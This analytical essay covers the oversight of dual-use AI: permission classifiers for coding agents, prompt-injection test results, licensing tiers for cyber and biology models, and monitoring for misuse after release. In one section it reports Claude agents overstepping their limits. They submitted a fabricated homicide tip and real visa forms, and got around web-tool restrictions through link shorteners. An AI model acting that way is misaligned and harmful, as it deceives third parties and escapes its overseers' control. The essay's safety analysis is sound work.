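The 81% comes from *Measuring the Permission Gate* (2026), an independent study summarised in Machine Heart's *Can Claude Code’s Auto Mode Replace Human Review?*. The study's tasks made the user's aim clear but left open which systems the agent could touch or how much it could change. For example, a user might ask an agent to delete old test databases without saying which ones count as old, and a command that deletes the wrong database would look just like one that deletes the right one.

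These tasks were deliberately ambiguous, so 81% isn't an estimate for everyday work. The result shows that a classifier performs badly when it lacks the fact that distinguishes the two uses. Anthropic's *Auto mode for Claude Code* also warns that a classifier can make mistakes when intentions are unclear or when it lacks information about the user's systems.

Supplying the missing fact seems to help. The artificial attacks in the table came from Apollo Research, a British AI safety company. Anthropic responded mainly by giving the classifier more information about the environment it was protecting, and the miss rate fell from 12% to 7%. The classifier now checks whether the destination is public or private before Claude uploads code, because the same upload can be routine or a serious leak depending on where it goes. For the old databases, the program could show the user a list of names and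 ask her to confirm it once.

Results on prompt injection are better. Trajectory Labs, which Anthropic commissioned, tried 72 attack scenarios ten times each, and none of the 720 attempts succeeded against the Claude models in auto mode. Against GPT-5.6 Sol, an OpenAI model with a comparable automatic review, 5.83% of attempts succeeded. But even with permission checks switched off, only 0.09% of attacks succeeded against Anthropic's latest models, so most of the protection came from the models themselves. Because ten attempts at the same scenario are not independent tests, it is safer to count only the 72 scenarios, and on that count the true success rate for new attacks of this kind could still be as high as about 4%.

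Anthropic still recommends that people review high-stakes changes to production systems, which real customers depend on. Given how people treat frequent prompts, that advice will work only if these reviews are rare and reviewers have time to do them properly.

### The false tip and the visa forms

Anthropic's *Investigating unintended model actions in our evaluations and internal use* (9 October 2026) describes what happened when agents reached real websites without adequate checks. Claude models ran commands on other people's servers, reached data behind a fee or an access token, used link-shortening services to get around limits on a web tool, and submitted sensitive forms. Some of the sites belonged to federal, state and local government agencies. Anthropic says the cases had "minimal real-world impact".

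In the best-known case, Claude Haiku 4.5 had the harmless assignment of inventing example tasks for randomly chosen web pages and then performing them. On 18 July it reached a Philadelphia police page about an unsolved murder and filled in the tip form. It wrote that it recalled "seeing someone matching the description" near the scene, although the site contained no description of a suspect.

Bot Mutiny's *Anthropic Says Its Claude Model Sent Philadelphia Police a False Homicide Tip* (2026) reports that Claude's instructions had ruled out logging in, creating accounts, entering personal data, buying anything and submitting anything destructive, but not forms in general. Block-lists usually leave gaps like this. A list of approved sites wouldn't have suited an exercise on random pages, but software that let the agent read pages but not submit anything would have prevented the tip, whatever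 the model wrote.

The control that worked was on the recipient's side. The police website marked the tip as spam, and nobody investigated it. Anthropic didn't discover the tip until 28 September, 72 days later, and told the police in October. The police called the delay "unacceptable" and, as Fortune's *Anthropic's Claude AI submits a false tip* (2026) reports, pointed out that unsolved cases involve real victims and grieving families. A more convincing tip could have taken up days of detectives' time or led them to question an innocent person.

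Cross (2026), in *Anthropic AI Agent Filed Real Visa Forms on US Gov Site*, reports that agents also submitted 20 incomplete visa applications on the US State Department's website after practice environments had failed to load. EconoTimes' *Anthropic Revises AI Evaluations After Visa Applications, False Homicide Tip* (2026) dates one application to May and the other 19 to August, and says officials hadn't processed any of them when the problem came to light. Filling in a practice form takes the same skills and keystrokes as filling in the real one, but the web address is different, so an allow-list containing only the practice site would have stopped all 20.

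Anthropic attributes most of the cases in its report to "persistence", meaning that when Claude couldn't complete a task, it worked around a restriction instead of stopping. The false tip was probably different, because Claude seems to have been producing example content with no goal beyond the exercise. Training a model to give up more readily might therefore help with the visa forms but do little about the tip, while blocking submissions would deal with both.

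### What Anthropic changed

In August Anthropic had already announced a classifier that monitors for attempts to break out of a test environment and for unexpected internet access. Anthropic's *Improving our alignment and security efforts* explains that the classifier blocks the action before the tool call runs, ends the task and alerts a person. Checking before the tool call is right, but the false tip involved neither a breakout attempt nor unexpected internet access. The exercise gave Claude internet access on purpose, and the form was on a page Claude was supposed to use.

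After the October findings, Anthropic switched off live internet access for all its internal evaluations until it can confirm that its monitoring reliably catches such behaviour. It moved some tests offline, stopped others and began moving its internal agents onto centrally managed systems with stronger containment. It is also changing how it trains its models but acknowledges that training alone isn't yet enough.

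Anthropic also built new blocking tools and says they stopped every case in the report when it tested them. This is weak evidence about future cases, because the developers already knew what the reported cases looked like. Rijo (2026), in *Anthropic cuts web access in all internal tests after 4 Claude workarounds*, notes that the report doesn't give the number of incidents. Even if the tools blocked 30 out of 30 new, independent cases, their true miss rate could still be about 10%.

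Disconnecting the agents is far more reliable, but it prevents Anthropic from measuring how well they handle real websites. The White House responded by requiring AI companies to report such incidents (Curi, Caputo and Fried, 2026, *Anthropic breaches spark White House AI reporting mandate*). Reporting could make the next delay shorter than 72 days, but it happens only after the agent has acted.

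### Who makes the decision

A consumer agent can't be disconnected from real websites, because people buy it to act on them. Suppose it can send email and make purchases through any account its user connects.

The user's most important decision therefore comes when she connects an account, perhaps weeks before the agent does anything risky with it. Someone who connects her email to get meeting reminders may not realise that she could also be letting the agent write to her employer. Separate permissions for reading, drafting and sending would make the choice clearer. It would also make sense to require confirmation before the agent emails a new recipient, because the email can't be taken back, but not before it orders $15 of coffee filters.

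In a company, someone other than the person running the agent can set its limits. Administrators of Claude Code can add rules that block an action, such as sending the company's code to an outside site, even when an employee asks for it. Unlike the drone owner who can unscrew a lock, the employee can't remove these rules, provided the agent runs on systems that the company controls.

A developer can also train the model to stop and ask when it is unsure whether it has permission. This would be most useful where nobody has written a rule, as with the police form, but only if the model recognises that it needs permission. Its reliability also depends on the training, whereas a program that blocks form submissions doesn't depend on the model's behaviour.

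The user or an administrator should also be able to stop the agent in the middle of a task, no matter who sets its limits. Stopping it limits the damage from a long series of actions but can't reverse those already taken. If someone stops an agent after it has sent 20 of 500 emails, the remaining 480 won't go out, but 20 people already have the message.

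## Licensing the user and the setting

A program that checks an AI agent's commands can detect which server the agent is about to attack, but not whether the server's owner agreed to a test. Under deployment-context licensing, a licensing office checks in advance whether the owner agreed, and the program can compare each command with the terms of the licence.

Most of the checks described so far look for signs of harm, whereas a licence admits people who can show evidence of a legitimate purpose. Suppose 100,000 people ask an AI company for help running exploits, and 10 of them are criminals. The company asks each for a signed contract with the client whose systems they will test. If 60% of the honest people can produce one and 5% of the criminals can forge one, a contract has a likelihood ratio of 0.05 ÷ 0.6, or about 0.083. The odds of being a criminal are about 1 in 10,000 among all applicants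 and about 1 in 120,000 among those with a contract. But the company also turns away about 40,000 honest people, such as students who don't have clients yet.

### The steps of issuing a licence

Suppose a security firm wants to use an AI agent to test a hospital's network. The licensor first checks identity by confirming that the firm exists and that the applicant works there. It then establishes the purpose, a security test, and the place, the hospital's network addresses. The hospital should confirm both because, as Irregular's *Navigating Dual-Use* points out, anyone can claim to be testing their own system.

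The licensor also sets conditions, such as requiring the firm to work at night and leave patient monitors alone. The licence should expire when the contract does, so that the firm has to prove the facts again before the next test. The licensor needs a way to withdraw permission if the firm breaks the conditions. It can cut off access in seconds if the agent runs on its own servers, but withdrawing a drone owner's licence doesn't take away the drone.

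### Spraying from aircraft

The US aviation regulator, the FAA, licenses crop spraying under Part 137 of its regulations. Anyone who spreads pesticide, fertiliser or seed from an aircraft, including a drone, generally needs an agricultural aircraft operator certificate. Applicants must show that they know how to survey an area before a flight, handle the chemicals safely and recognise the symptoms of poisoning.

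A farmer with a private certificate can't spray for pay, and may spray only land he owns or rents, or land where he has a stake in the crop. A commercial operator may work for other people but must record the customer, the date, and the name and quantity of the material, and keep the records for a year. Spraying over a congested area requires written approval from the local authorities and a plan that the FAA has accepted. European rules for riskier drone flights also focus on the operation. The operator describes the planned flights and their risks, and the national authority decides whether to authorise them.

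These conditions cover what distinguishes a crop sprayer from an attacker, including whose land is below and what is in the tank. But nothing in the aircraft checks them, and an attacker can buy a spraying drone and fill it without a certificate. A licence is more effective when a supplier has to see it before handing over the goods. American dealers, for example, may sell the most hazardous pesticides only to people with a separate applicator's licence or to those working under them. The dealer checks the licence before the drone is loaded, but this doesn't help if the attacker uses a chemical that anyone can buy.

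The FAA certificate lasts until the operator gives it up or the FAA suspends or revokes it, so an operator who qualified ten years ago may still hold it while now doing quite different work.

### Laboratories and biology models

The United States has a much stricter licence for laboratories that hold certain dangerous pathogens and toxins, such as the anthrax bacterium and the Ebola virus. Under the Federal Select Agent Program, a laboratory registers the organisms it holds, the work it will do, the rooms it will use and the people who will have access. The FBI checks each of those people. Registration lasts at most three years, and a laboratory needs approval before sending a listed organism to another laboratory.

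An unregistered attacker therefore can't simply order a sample from a registered laboratory. He might still try to build the organism from synthetic DNA, in which case the DNA supplier has to stop him through its own customer checks.

Developers of biology models can use the same kind of evidence about laboratories and researchers. Anthropic's *Claude Mythos 5.2* says life scientists can apply to use the model's advanced biology functions through a verification programme. IntuitionLabs described the programme as invitation-only when Anthropic released the previous version in September 2026.

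Registration with the pathogen programme would be good evidence that a biologist has passed a background check, but most biologists don't work with listed organisms and have nothing to register. Someone designing an enzyme for laundry detergent would need to prove her purpose in another way. This kind of managed access also works only while the developer keeps the model on a server.

### OpenAI's levels of cyber access

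Under a trusted access programme, an AI developer gives verified users model functions that it refuses to others. OpenAI's *Scaling Trusted Access for Cyber with GPT‑5.5 and GPT‑5.5‑Cyber* (2026) described three levels of access in May. The general public got GPT-5.5 with standard safeguards. Verified defenders got the same model with fewer refusals, and a smaller group, under stronger verification, got GPT-5.5-Cyber.

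OpenAI gave two examples of how the levels differ. In the first, a user asks for an exploit for a published flaw in React Server Components, software used to build websites. The standard model refuses, but the version for verified defenders writes the exploit and a deliberately vulnerable server to try it on. In the second, the user asks to test the exploit on a live website by making its server run a harmless command. The version for verified defenders refuses, and only GPT-5.5-Cyber agrees. It writes a program to attack the site and tries the program on the practice server.

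OpenAI trained GPT-5.5-Cyber mainly to be more permissive than GPT-5.5 and did not intend it to be significantly more capable. The two models therefore have similar capabilities, and the licence determines whether the user gets help with the last step. This is a sensible place for the boundary, because practising on one's own server harms nobody.

But the second request doesn't show who owns the website. The model helps because OpenAI has vetted the user, and would presumably do the same if that user named a stranger's site. OpenAI acknowledges that expanding access responsibly will require more confidence about which systems users are targeting and whether their work is authorised.

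OpenAI's *Expanding Daybreak as the Cyber Defense Window Narrows* (2026) introduced two tiers in August, Daybreak Blue and Daybreak Red. OpenAI tested them on advanced requests, such as getting past a login or combining several exploits. GPT-5.6 Sol completed 1.5% of these for ordinary users and 2.0% for Blue users. GPT-5.6-Cyber, available only to Red users, completed 95.0%.

A Blue licence makes almost no difference for this kind of work, because it removes OpenAI's separate filters but GPT-5.6 Sol itself still refuses. The Red licence makes a very large difference, and a criminal who got into a Red account would benefit as much as an honest tester. OpenAI had also trained GPT-5.6-Cyber to be better at some specialised tasks, so the tiers now differ in capability as well as permission. The gain was uneven, though, and GPT-5.6 Sol did better on a test of finding and reporting flaws.

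Under OpenAI's current rules, individuals can apply only for Blue, and they need a paid plan, an identity check and a physical security key. Red is for organisations, which must use it in the workspace or project named in their approval. *OpenAI debuts new cybersecurity-focused AI model* (Shao, 2026) reported that OpenAI first released GPT-6 Cyber to a small number of approved customers. The model still requires separate approval on top of Red. A newer model, GPT-6.2 Cyber, was out by 2 December.

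The table compares OpenAI's programme with the two government licences.

| | Spraying certificate (Part 137) | Laboratory registration | OpenAI's Daybreak |
|---|---|---|---|
| Identity | Operator with the required knowledge and skill | Organisation, plus an FBI check on each person with access | Verified individual (Blue only) or organisation |
| Purpose | Farming, forestry and pest control | Stated work with listed organisms or toxins | Authorised security work |
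| Place | For private operators, land where they have an interest | Named rooms or buildings | Approved account or project, and systems the user may test |
| Conditions | No hazard to people or property below | Security and safety plans | No resale, no use for outside customers |
| Renewal | None | At least every three years | Users must meet new security rules to keep access |
| Effect of withdrawal | Operator keeps the drone | Laboratory has to give up the organisms | Access to the model ends |

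### Anthropic's Mythos models

Anthropic began with a much shorter list of users. In April 2026 it withheld Claude Mythos Preview from the public because of the model's hacking ability, and gave it to selected organisations through Project Glasswing. According to Fortune (2026), these included Apple, Google, JPMorganChase and roughly 40 others that build or maintain critical software. Axios' *OpenAI opens powerful cyber tools to verified users* (2026) contrasted this with OpenAI's effort to make its tools widely available to defenders.

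A short list of users is easier to vet, but it leaves out most defenders. Anthropic's *Expanding Project Glasswing* (2026) reported in June that the first partners had found more than 10,000 serious flaws, and announced that about 150 more organisations would join. It also predicted that hundreds of thousands of organisations, researchers and software maintainers would need tools this advanced. Even if the number were only 100,000, a programme with 200 members would reach 0.2% of them.

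Since June, Anthropic has released the same underlying model with different safeguards under two names, Fable for the public and Mythos for vetted users. On a test of scientific research tasks, Mythos 5.2 scored 75.3% and Fable 5.2 scored 74.6%. Anthropic attributes the gap to tasks on which Fable's safeguards intervened, so the safeguards seem to hinder ordinary scientific work only slightly. But according to Anthropic's *Expanding the Cyber Verification Program* (2026), the safeguards on its public models block most security work.

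That announcement, in October, created three tiers of access. *Anthropic, Cyber Verification Program 3단계 개편* (2026), a Korean summary, explains that individual researchers can apply for the lowest tier, which covers defensive work such as responding to an attack or analysing malicious software. Penetration testing, in which someone with permission attacks a system to find its weaknesses, requires the middle tier, which is open only to organisations.

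*Bringing the cybersecurity capabilities of Claude Mythos 5 to more defenders* (2026) describes another Anthropic product, which lets customers benefit from Mythos without direct access to it. The product scans a customer's code and returns a list of flaws and suggested fixes. The customer can't ask Mythos to write an exploit. This limits the harm a malicious customer could do, but a detailed description of a flaw is useful to attackers too. The product is meant for code that customers own, but someone who scanned a copy of open-source software that hospitals use could give the description of a flaw to another model and ask it for an exploit.

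### Intended purpose in the EU AI Act

The EU's AI Act bases many of its rules on a system's "intended purpose", meaning the use, context and conditions that the provider specifies in its instructions, advertising and technical documents. For example, a provider that sells document-ranking software for searching a company's files has few duties. If it sells the same software for ranking job applicants, the system is "high-risk", and the provider has to manage its risks, document how it works and make human oversight possible.

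Some of the Act's bans also depend on the setting. An employer can't use AI to infer workers' emotions from their faces, except for medical or safety reasons.

That ban has applied since 2 February 2025. The high-risk rules were due to follow on 2 August 2026. In May 2026, the EU's institutions agreed to postpone them to 2 December 2027 for listed uses such as hiring, and to 2 August 2028 for AI in products that other EU safety laws cover.

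The Act is weaker than a licence because the provider declares the purpose and, for most listed uses, assesses its own compliance. A company could sell a hiring tool as general document software. The Act partly addresses this by transferring the provider's duties to a customer who puts a general system to a high-risk use. The customer knows what the use is, but a regulator still has to discover it if the customer doesn't disclose it.

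### Wybitul's case for access controls

Wybitul (2025), in *Access Controls Will Solve the Dual-Use Dilemma*, argues for licensing users of AI models more generally. For example, a vaccine designer needs to know which features of a virus's surface proteins human antibodies recognise, and so might somebody trying to make a virus that antibodies miss. A filter that processes only the text of the question can't reliably distinguish between them. An attacker can also split an obviously harmful question into several ordinary ones that the filter will allow.

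Under Wybitul's proposal, experts would sort knowledge into categories. Anyone could ask about basic biology. Protocols for the gene-editing method CRISPR might require an identity check, which costs under $2, and questions about viral surface proteins might require a biosafety certificate. The system would classify each answer while the model was writing it and check whether the user had the right credentials.

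The proposal is most attractive for questions that models already refuse, because honest users could then get answers. Wybitul calls this a strict improvement, since developers could make the checks demanding enough to deter nearly all attackers. But an attacker with forged documents might pass the checks and get answers that a flat refusal would have withheld.

Requiring verification for questions that models now answer would inconvenience honest users. To estimate how often, Wybitul considers a deliberately crude system that would require verification for every question about pathogens. In a dataset of one million conversations with Claude, 0.85% had topic descriptions containing terms such as "virus", "immune" or "infect". Wybitul treats this as an upper limit and considers it acceptable, since an existing filter wrongly refuses about 0.5% of queries.

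The 0.85% is a useful rough figure, but the true share could be higher. It comes from labels given to groups of conversations, so a virology question in a group labelled as homework help wouldn't be counted, while a question about computer viruses might be. The data also cover only free and Pro accounts, which leaves out business customers such as drug companies.

The share of people who face the check could be much higher than the 0.85% of conversations that are about pathogens. If someone had 100 conversations a year, each with an independent 0.85% chance of being about pathogens, they would have a 57% chance of facing the check at least once. In practice these questions probably come mostly from biologists and students, so fewer people would be affected, but they would face the check often. A one-time identity check would be a small nuisance for them, but requiring a biosafety certificate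 would exclude most of the students.

Even with these corrections, the argument holds up well for pathogens. If all 8,500 relevant conversations in the dataset came from different people, checking their identities at $2 each would cost $17,000, which is very little if it makes a pandemic even slightly less likely. But Wybitul doesn't estimate how many attackers the checks would stop, and an identity check mainly leaves a record for investigators. The calculation is much less favourable for hacking. Programming is one of the most common uses of AI models, and almost any program can have a security flaw, so a similarly crude rule would interrupt far more people.

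### Legitimate users who can't get a licence

Irregular suggests requiring verification mainly for expert-level techniques, because the people who need them usually work for known organisations. That is a good general rule, but it disadvantages independent researchers. The upper tiers at OpenAI and Anthropic are closed to individual applicants, even though people working alone have found many important flaws.

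Nationality can exclude people too. US law bars most citizens of countries that the government designates as sponsors of terrorism from handling the listed pathogens, unless they are permanent US residents. According to tbreak, Anthropic initially offered Mythos 5.1 only to some US organisations. Kelly (2026), in *Anthropic reportedly withholds access to Mythos 5.1 from UK safety testing body*, reported that Anthropic had left the UK AI Security Institute out of testing a model before release for the first time. The institute had tested earlier Mythos models, so doubts about its competence are unlikely to explain the decision.

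Selective access gives AI companies considerable power over their customers' industry, a concern raised in Axios' *Anthropic and OpenAI are now cybersecurity's kingmakers* (2026). A security company with access to the best model can outcompete one that is still waiting for approval. Decisions about access would be fairer if developers published their criteria and let applicants appeal to someone outside the company. Wybitul also recommends manual approval for people whose countries don't issue the usual certificates.

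Even an approved organisation may be unable to use its licence. O’Shei (2026), in *Enterprise cyber adoption needs hands on the ground*, observes that hospitals and local utilities often can't send live data to an outside company and don't have enough staff. OpenAI is offering essential services $25 million in cloud computing credits with GPT-6.2 Cyber, and engineers to help install it.

### The records a licence creates

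Licensing also links a person's name to sensitive questions. A security tester's requests can reveal flaws that her client hasn't fixed yet, and a biologist's can reveal an unpublished discovery. Anthropic keeps data from Mythos models for 30 days by default so it can look for misuse. It plans to let some customers store the prompts and answers on their own systems and run automated monitoring there. Anthropic would then hold less confidential material, though customers would still have to trust the monitoring software.

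### Stolen and resold accounts

Identity checks establish who opened an account, but somebody else may be using it. A thief may have stolen the login details, or the owner may have sold access.

A few resold accounts can undo much of the benefit of vetting users. Suppose a developer approves 10,000 honest users and mistakenly approves one criminal. If resellers obtain 10 of the honest users' accounts and share each with 20 different criminals, the number of criminals with access rises from 1 to 201.

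OpenAI's physical security keys defend well against theft because someone who steals a password still can't log in. Anthropic is requiring users in its lowest tier to adopt phishing-resistant login methods by 15 December 2026, and to stop using API keys. API keys, the strings of characters that let a program use the model, are easy to copy or sell.

None of this stops a licensed user from selling access by logging in with his own key and passing other people's requests to the model. OpenAI forbids resale and requires organisations using GPT-6 Cyber through its API to connect from approved IP addresses. That would block a buyer who connected directly, but not one whose requests went through the seller's office. To catch the resale in that case, the developer would have to notice a change in how the account was used.

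### Licensees who change purpose

The US anthrax attacks of 2001 are the best-known case of suspected misuse by an insider. Letters containing anthrax spores killed five people and sickened 17 others. The FBI concluded that the sender was Bruce Ivins, a scientist at an army laboratory who had worked on anthrax vaccines for years. He died in 2008 before prosecutors could charge him, and a scientific review later found that the laboratory evidence alone couldn't prove where the spores came from. If the FBI was right, the attacker was a skilled scientist whose job gave him a legitimate reason to handle the organism.

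The United States has since tightened its background checks, but no check at the time of hiring can predict what someone will want ten years later. Frequent renewal helps with changes that leave evidence, such as a criminal conviction or the end of a research project, but not with a private change of mind. Laboratories can reduce this risk by requiring two people to be present for the most dangerous work, since an attacker would then have to deceive or recruit a colleague.

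Similarly, a security tester could use a Red account against a former employer. OpenAI's *GPT‑6 Cyber* describes a model trained to stay within the scope that researchers set. This training should help keep the model from straying beyond the agreed targets, but it won't protect the former employer if the tester dishonestly adds its server to those targets, unless someone else has to confirm them.

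### When the customer is a government

A supplier can enforce its conditions only if it can afford to refuse the customer. In July 2025 Anthropic signed an agreement worth up to $200 million with the US Defense Department. Anthropic barred the use of its models for mass surveillance of Americans or for fully autonomous weapons. In early 2026 the department demanded permission for every lawful use, and Anthropic refused to drop the two limits.

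On 27 February President Trump told federal agencies to stop using Anthropic's products. The defence secretary, Pete Hegseth, said he would designate the company a supply-chain risk, a label that can keep its products out of military contracts. Anthropic went to court. In March a federal judge in California temporarily blocked the government's measures, but in April an appeals court in Washington declined to suspend a designation made under a separate law while it considered the case.

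The department argued that the law should determine what the armed forces may do, and that a private company shouldn't have a veto. This argument is serious because a commander can't safely rely on software whose supplier might object during an operation. Anthropic replied that current models aren't reliable enough to control weapons without a person, and that the law hasn't caught up with AI's ability to combine scattered data into a detailed picture of someone's life. A model that summarises a foreign army's messages can summarise citizens' messages just as well, so no test of the model could determine which uses to allow.

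OpenAI announced its own agreement with the department on the night of Trump's order. The company accepted lawful use as the general standard, but said the contract contained similar limits and the models would run in the cloud with OpenAI's own safeguards. A supplier that runs its own safeguards has more control than one that relies on a written promise. Even so, it may not be able to tell from a request to analyse messages whose messages they are or why the government wants them.

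A government can also overrule a supplier's decisions about its other customers. In June the United States used export control powers to order Anthropic to suspend access to Fable 5 and Mythos 5, and the company disabled both models worldwide. Fable 5 returned on 1 July, and Anthropic restored Mythos 5 to a set of US organisations with the government's approval. Meanwhile, an organisation that relied on Mythos 5 to check its software had lost access without breaking any condition of its licence.

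## Monitoring use after release

End-use monitoring tracks what people do with a system, so it can catch a scientist or security tester who starts using it for a different purpose after getting a licence.

Monitoring can also pick up patterns that no single action reveals. Anthropic's *Detecting and countering misuse of AI* (2026) describes a procurement manager at a Moscow design bureau who used Claude to request price quotes, draft tender documents and look up suppliers. Each request looked like ordinary office work, but together they showed someone buying European goods through China and Hong Kong to get around trade controls on Russia.

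Several weak signs can add up to strong evidence. If each of ten independent signs is twice as common among smugglers as among honest buyers, their combined likelihood ratio is 2¹⁰, or about 1,000.

### Government checks on exported goods

The United States has three main programmes for checking what happens to sensitive exports.

| Programme | Run by | What it covers | Recent figures |
|---|---|---|---|
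| End-use checks | Commerce Department | Dual-use goods | 1,840 checks in fiscal year 2025 |
| Blue Lantern | State Department | Arms that companies export under licence | More than 390 checks begun in fiscal year 2025 |
| Golden Sentry | Defense Department | Arms that the US government sells or gives to other governments | More than 150 possible violations on record by February 2025 |

A Commerce Department check begins with a specialist who searches shipping records, licences and intelligence reports for risky shipments. The specialist tells the foreign government or the company that a visit is coming. An officer, usually based at a US embassy, then visits to see whether the goods are there and the buyer is using them as promised. The Commerce Department Office of Inspector General's *Audit of the Bureau of Industry and Security’s Enforcement* (2026) lists three possible ratings: "favorable"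 means the buyer is complying, "unfavorable" means there are signs of a violation, and "unverified" means the officer couldn't complete the check. After an unfavorable or unverified rating, the specialist should put the company on a watch list.

Commerce rated 80% of its 676 checks related to Russia and Belarus in fiscal years 2022 and 2023 favourable, 6% unfavourable and 14% unverified. Blue Lantern rated 27% of the cases it closed in fiscal year 2025 unfavourable, according to the law firm Sandler, Travis & Rosenberg. The most common reason was that the foreign company refused to cooperate (55 cases), and in another 20 cases officials couldn't confirm the order or the delivery. Commerce would probably have rated many of these cases unverified, so Blue Lantern's figure is better compared with Commerce's unfavourable and unverified ratings combined, which come to about 20%. Neither percentage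 shows how many exports are diverted overall, because officials check the shipments that worry them most.

Officials can visit very few buyers. The Commerce Department Office of Inspector General's *Audit of the Bureau of Industry and Security's Enforcement Efforts* (2026) counted 174 post-shipment checks on nearly 1.8 million exports to China and Hong Kong in fiscal year 2024, or about one in 10,000. The share must be higher for sensitive goods, since the total appears to include all exports. Of 642 checks that officials had selected over five years, 99 were still open in the bureau's system, and nobody had carried out 23 of those. In 13 cases with bad results, specialists hadn't put the Chinese companies on the watch list, so the visits didn't increase scrutiny of their next orders. Managers learned of the backlog from the auditors, partly because their software couldn't send reminders.

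More staff would help. GAO, the US Congress's audit office, found that BIS had 585 funded positions in 2024, up from 403 in 2013, but BIS staff also write rules and process licences. The Intercept (2025) reported that the Defense Department's tracking of sensitive weapons in Ukraine improved markedly once it had more staff and made more checks.

Golden Sentry requires US officials to make at least one routine check every quarter in each country, often during other work. For the most sensitive weapons, they also inspect the storage site and count the items by serial number every year. These inventories are good at finding missing equipment. One official discovered that some night vision devices were gone, and another always checks the seals on missile containers for tampering.

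Checking a serial number can show that an army still has its missile launcher, but not whom the army fired at. GAO's *U.S. Arms Transfers* (2025) cites an earlier finding that Golden Sentry wasn't designed to detect the use of weapons for unauthorised purposes. US officials learned of 12 possible violations from news reports or social media. The State Department has reported only three violations to Congress since 2019, and couldn't show that it had decided whether most of the others met the legal test for reporting.

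### Verifying where a chip is

Chips are easier to check remotely than missiles because they can respond to messages. In March 2026, US prosecutors charged three people with conspiring to send $2.5 billion of Super Micro servers to China through companies in Southeast Asia, according to the Bureau of Industry and Security's *Annual Report to Congress*. An officer could visit a warehouse there and find the servers in place a week before they left, but an automated check could run every day and might detect the move.

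The Chip Security Act, a bill that Senator Tom Cotton introduced in May 2025, would require advanced chips to have some means of verifying their location before export. In one proposed method, a trusted server near the declared location sends the chip a random number. The chip signs it with a secret key and sends it back, and the server times the reply. No signal travels faster than light, which covers about 300 kilometres in a millisecond, so:

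Maximum distance in kilometres = 300 × round-trip time in milliseconds ÷ 2

If a server in Singapore gets a reply from a chip in 4 milliseconds, the chip is at most 600 kilometres away. It can't be in Shenzhen, about 2,600 kilometres away, because a reply from there would take at least 17 milliseconds. The chip's owner can delay a reply but can't make it travel faster than light. A fast reply is therefore strong evidence that the chip is nearby, while a slow one may only mean the network is busy.

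This works only if the key stays inside the chip. An owner who extracted it could ship the chip to China and leave a cheap computer in Singapore to answer the location checks. A smuggler could also keep the chip offline, although its failure to respond would be a reason to investigate. Even a perfect location check can't identify a remote customer, so enforcing the November chip rule when a data centre changes customers still depends on its billing and ownership records.

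### Remote ID for drones

Remote ID allows a similar check on drones. Under FAA rules, most drones that require registration must broadcast an identification number, their position, height and speed, and the time. Drones with the function built in also broadcast the pilot's position, while those with an add-on module broadcast the take-off point. Anyone nearby can receive the signal on a suitable phone, but only the FAA and the authorities it permits can match the number to the owner's name.

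A single broadcast rarely shows why a drone is flying. A drone near a prison might belong to an estate agent filming a house. If the same drone hovers over the exercise yard at two in the morning on four nights, that explanation becomes unlikely, and the guards know where to look for the pilot. But they need receivers that store the broadcasts, because the signal usually carries only a short distance and the FAA doesn't collect it centrally.

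A drone's Remote ID broadcast doesn't identify its payload, so a crop sprayer carrying fertiliser and one carrying poison would send the same kind of message. An attacker can also switch off the transmitter, build a drone without one or broadcast a false identity. Remote ID therefore works best against careless pilots and smugglers who don't know how to disable it. It also helps guards recognise honest pilots and concentrate on drones that aren't broadcasting.

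Pilots lose the most privacy under the rule, since a stranger annoyed by a drone can find the person flying it. One pilot argued that the rule amounted to an unconstitutional search, but a federal appeals court in Washington rejected his challenge in 2022.

### What AI providers can see

An AI provider that keeps its users' conversations can see much more than an export officer or a drone receiver. Anthropic's September report covers operations the company disrupted between December 2025 and August 2026, including six cases that involved conventional weapons. Three were in China, two in Russia and one in Yemen.

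One of the Russian groups used Claude to program a swarm of attack drones. A rescue team could also use software that coordinates several drones and recognises objects on camera. But this group trained its recognition software on combat footage from Ukraine, sorted the targets into "enemy" and "friendly", and repeatedly used a point in the Donetsk region as its demonstration target. It designed the drones to select targets, including people, and detonate without human approval. Anthropic linked nine accounts to the group, eight of which had done only ordinary freelance work.

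In another case, a researcher in China was building software for planning how to jam radars and air defences. Partway through the project, the researcher changed the default scenario to 12 targets in Taiwan, which a review at the start would have missed.

The Yemeni group was developing guided rockets and ballistic missiles. It used several copies of Claude as a small engineering team, with one writing code, another doing research and a third reviewing the code. Anthropic's safeguards blocked many but not all of the requests. The group test-fired a rocket, which failed, and returned to Claude within hours to work out why.

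The five biology cases are harder to judge. In one, a classifier blocked a request for help with a grant application for research to make the chikungunya virus more transmissible and better at evading immunity. Such work might help vaccine designers, but the applicants planned to do it at a military research institute, which led Anthropic to investigate further. In another, a researcher exchanged thousands of messages with Claude about adapting bird flu to mammals. Stronger safeguards on newer models had confined this work to two of Anthropic's weakest models, which Anthropic estimates gave limited help.

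In two further cases, researchers were redesigning toxins in projects they described largely as medical. One researcher asked Claude to keep the identity of a bacterial toxin and viral proteins vague in progress reports. The request could be a sign of a weapons programme, or of a scientist worried about competitors.

Andrew Weber of the Council on Strategic Risks, who reviewed the report before publication, called the findings "chilling examples of state-sponsored biological weapons developers" in The New York Times' *Anthropic says it blocked possible efforts to build biological weapons*. Anthropic is more cautious. It says the people involved are working scientists and doesn't assert that they intended harm. The published evidence supports this caution, since most of it would also fit defensive or medical research.

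Anthropic banned the accounts in the two toxin cases for using Claude from countries where the company doesn't offer it, so it didn't have to prove what the research was for. Similarly, the Acheson-Lilienthal plan would have banned private uranium mines whatever their owners intended. But such a rule also shuts out harmless scientists. When Anthropic reviewed 30 days of activity linked to institutions of hostile states, it found about 35 research projects, most of them ordinary civilian science.

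These cases show that monitoring can uncover serious projects that individual requests don't reveal. We can't tell from them how often it succeeds, because Anthropic chose the most notable cases and doesn't say how many harmless users it investigated or estimate how many harmful ones it missed.

### The cost of false alarms

Suppose a provider has 1,000,000 accounts, 10 of them harmful. Its detector flags 90% of the harmful accounts and 0.5% of the harmless ones, a likelihood ratio of 180. Because harmful accounts are so rare, the detector still produces about 5,000 false alarms and only 9 true ones, so about 1 flagged account in 560 is harmful.

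The provider then gives every flagged account a second, independent review, which keeps 90% of the true alarms and 2% of the false ones.

| | Harmful accounts | Harmless accounts |
|---|---|---|
| All accounts | 10 | 999,990 |
| Flagged by the detector | 9 | About 5,000 |
| Still suspected after the second review | About 8 | About 100 |

About 1 in 13 of the remaining accounts is harmful. That justifies a proper investigation, but banning all of them would punish about 100 innocent people to stop 8 harmful ones. The two reviews have also wrongly cleared 2 of the original 10 harmful accounts.

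If each second review takes half an hour and each full investigation eight hours, the work comes to about 3,400 hours. Doing this every month would require about 22 full-time reviewers. With 100 million accounts and the same rates, it would require more than 2,200. Providers therefore have a strong reason to automate the second review as well.

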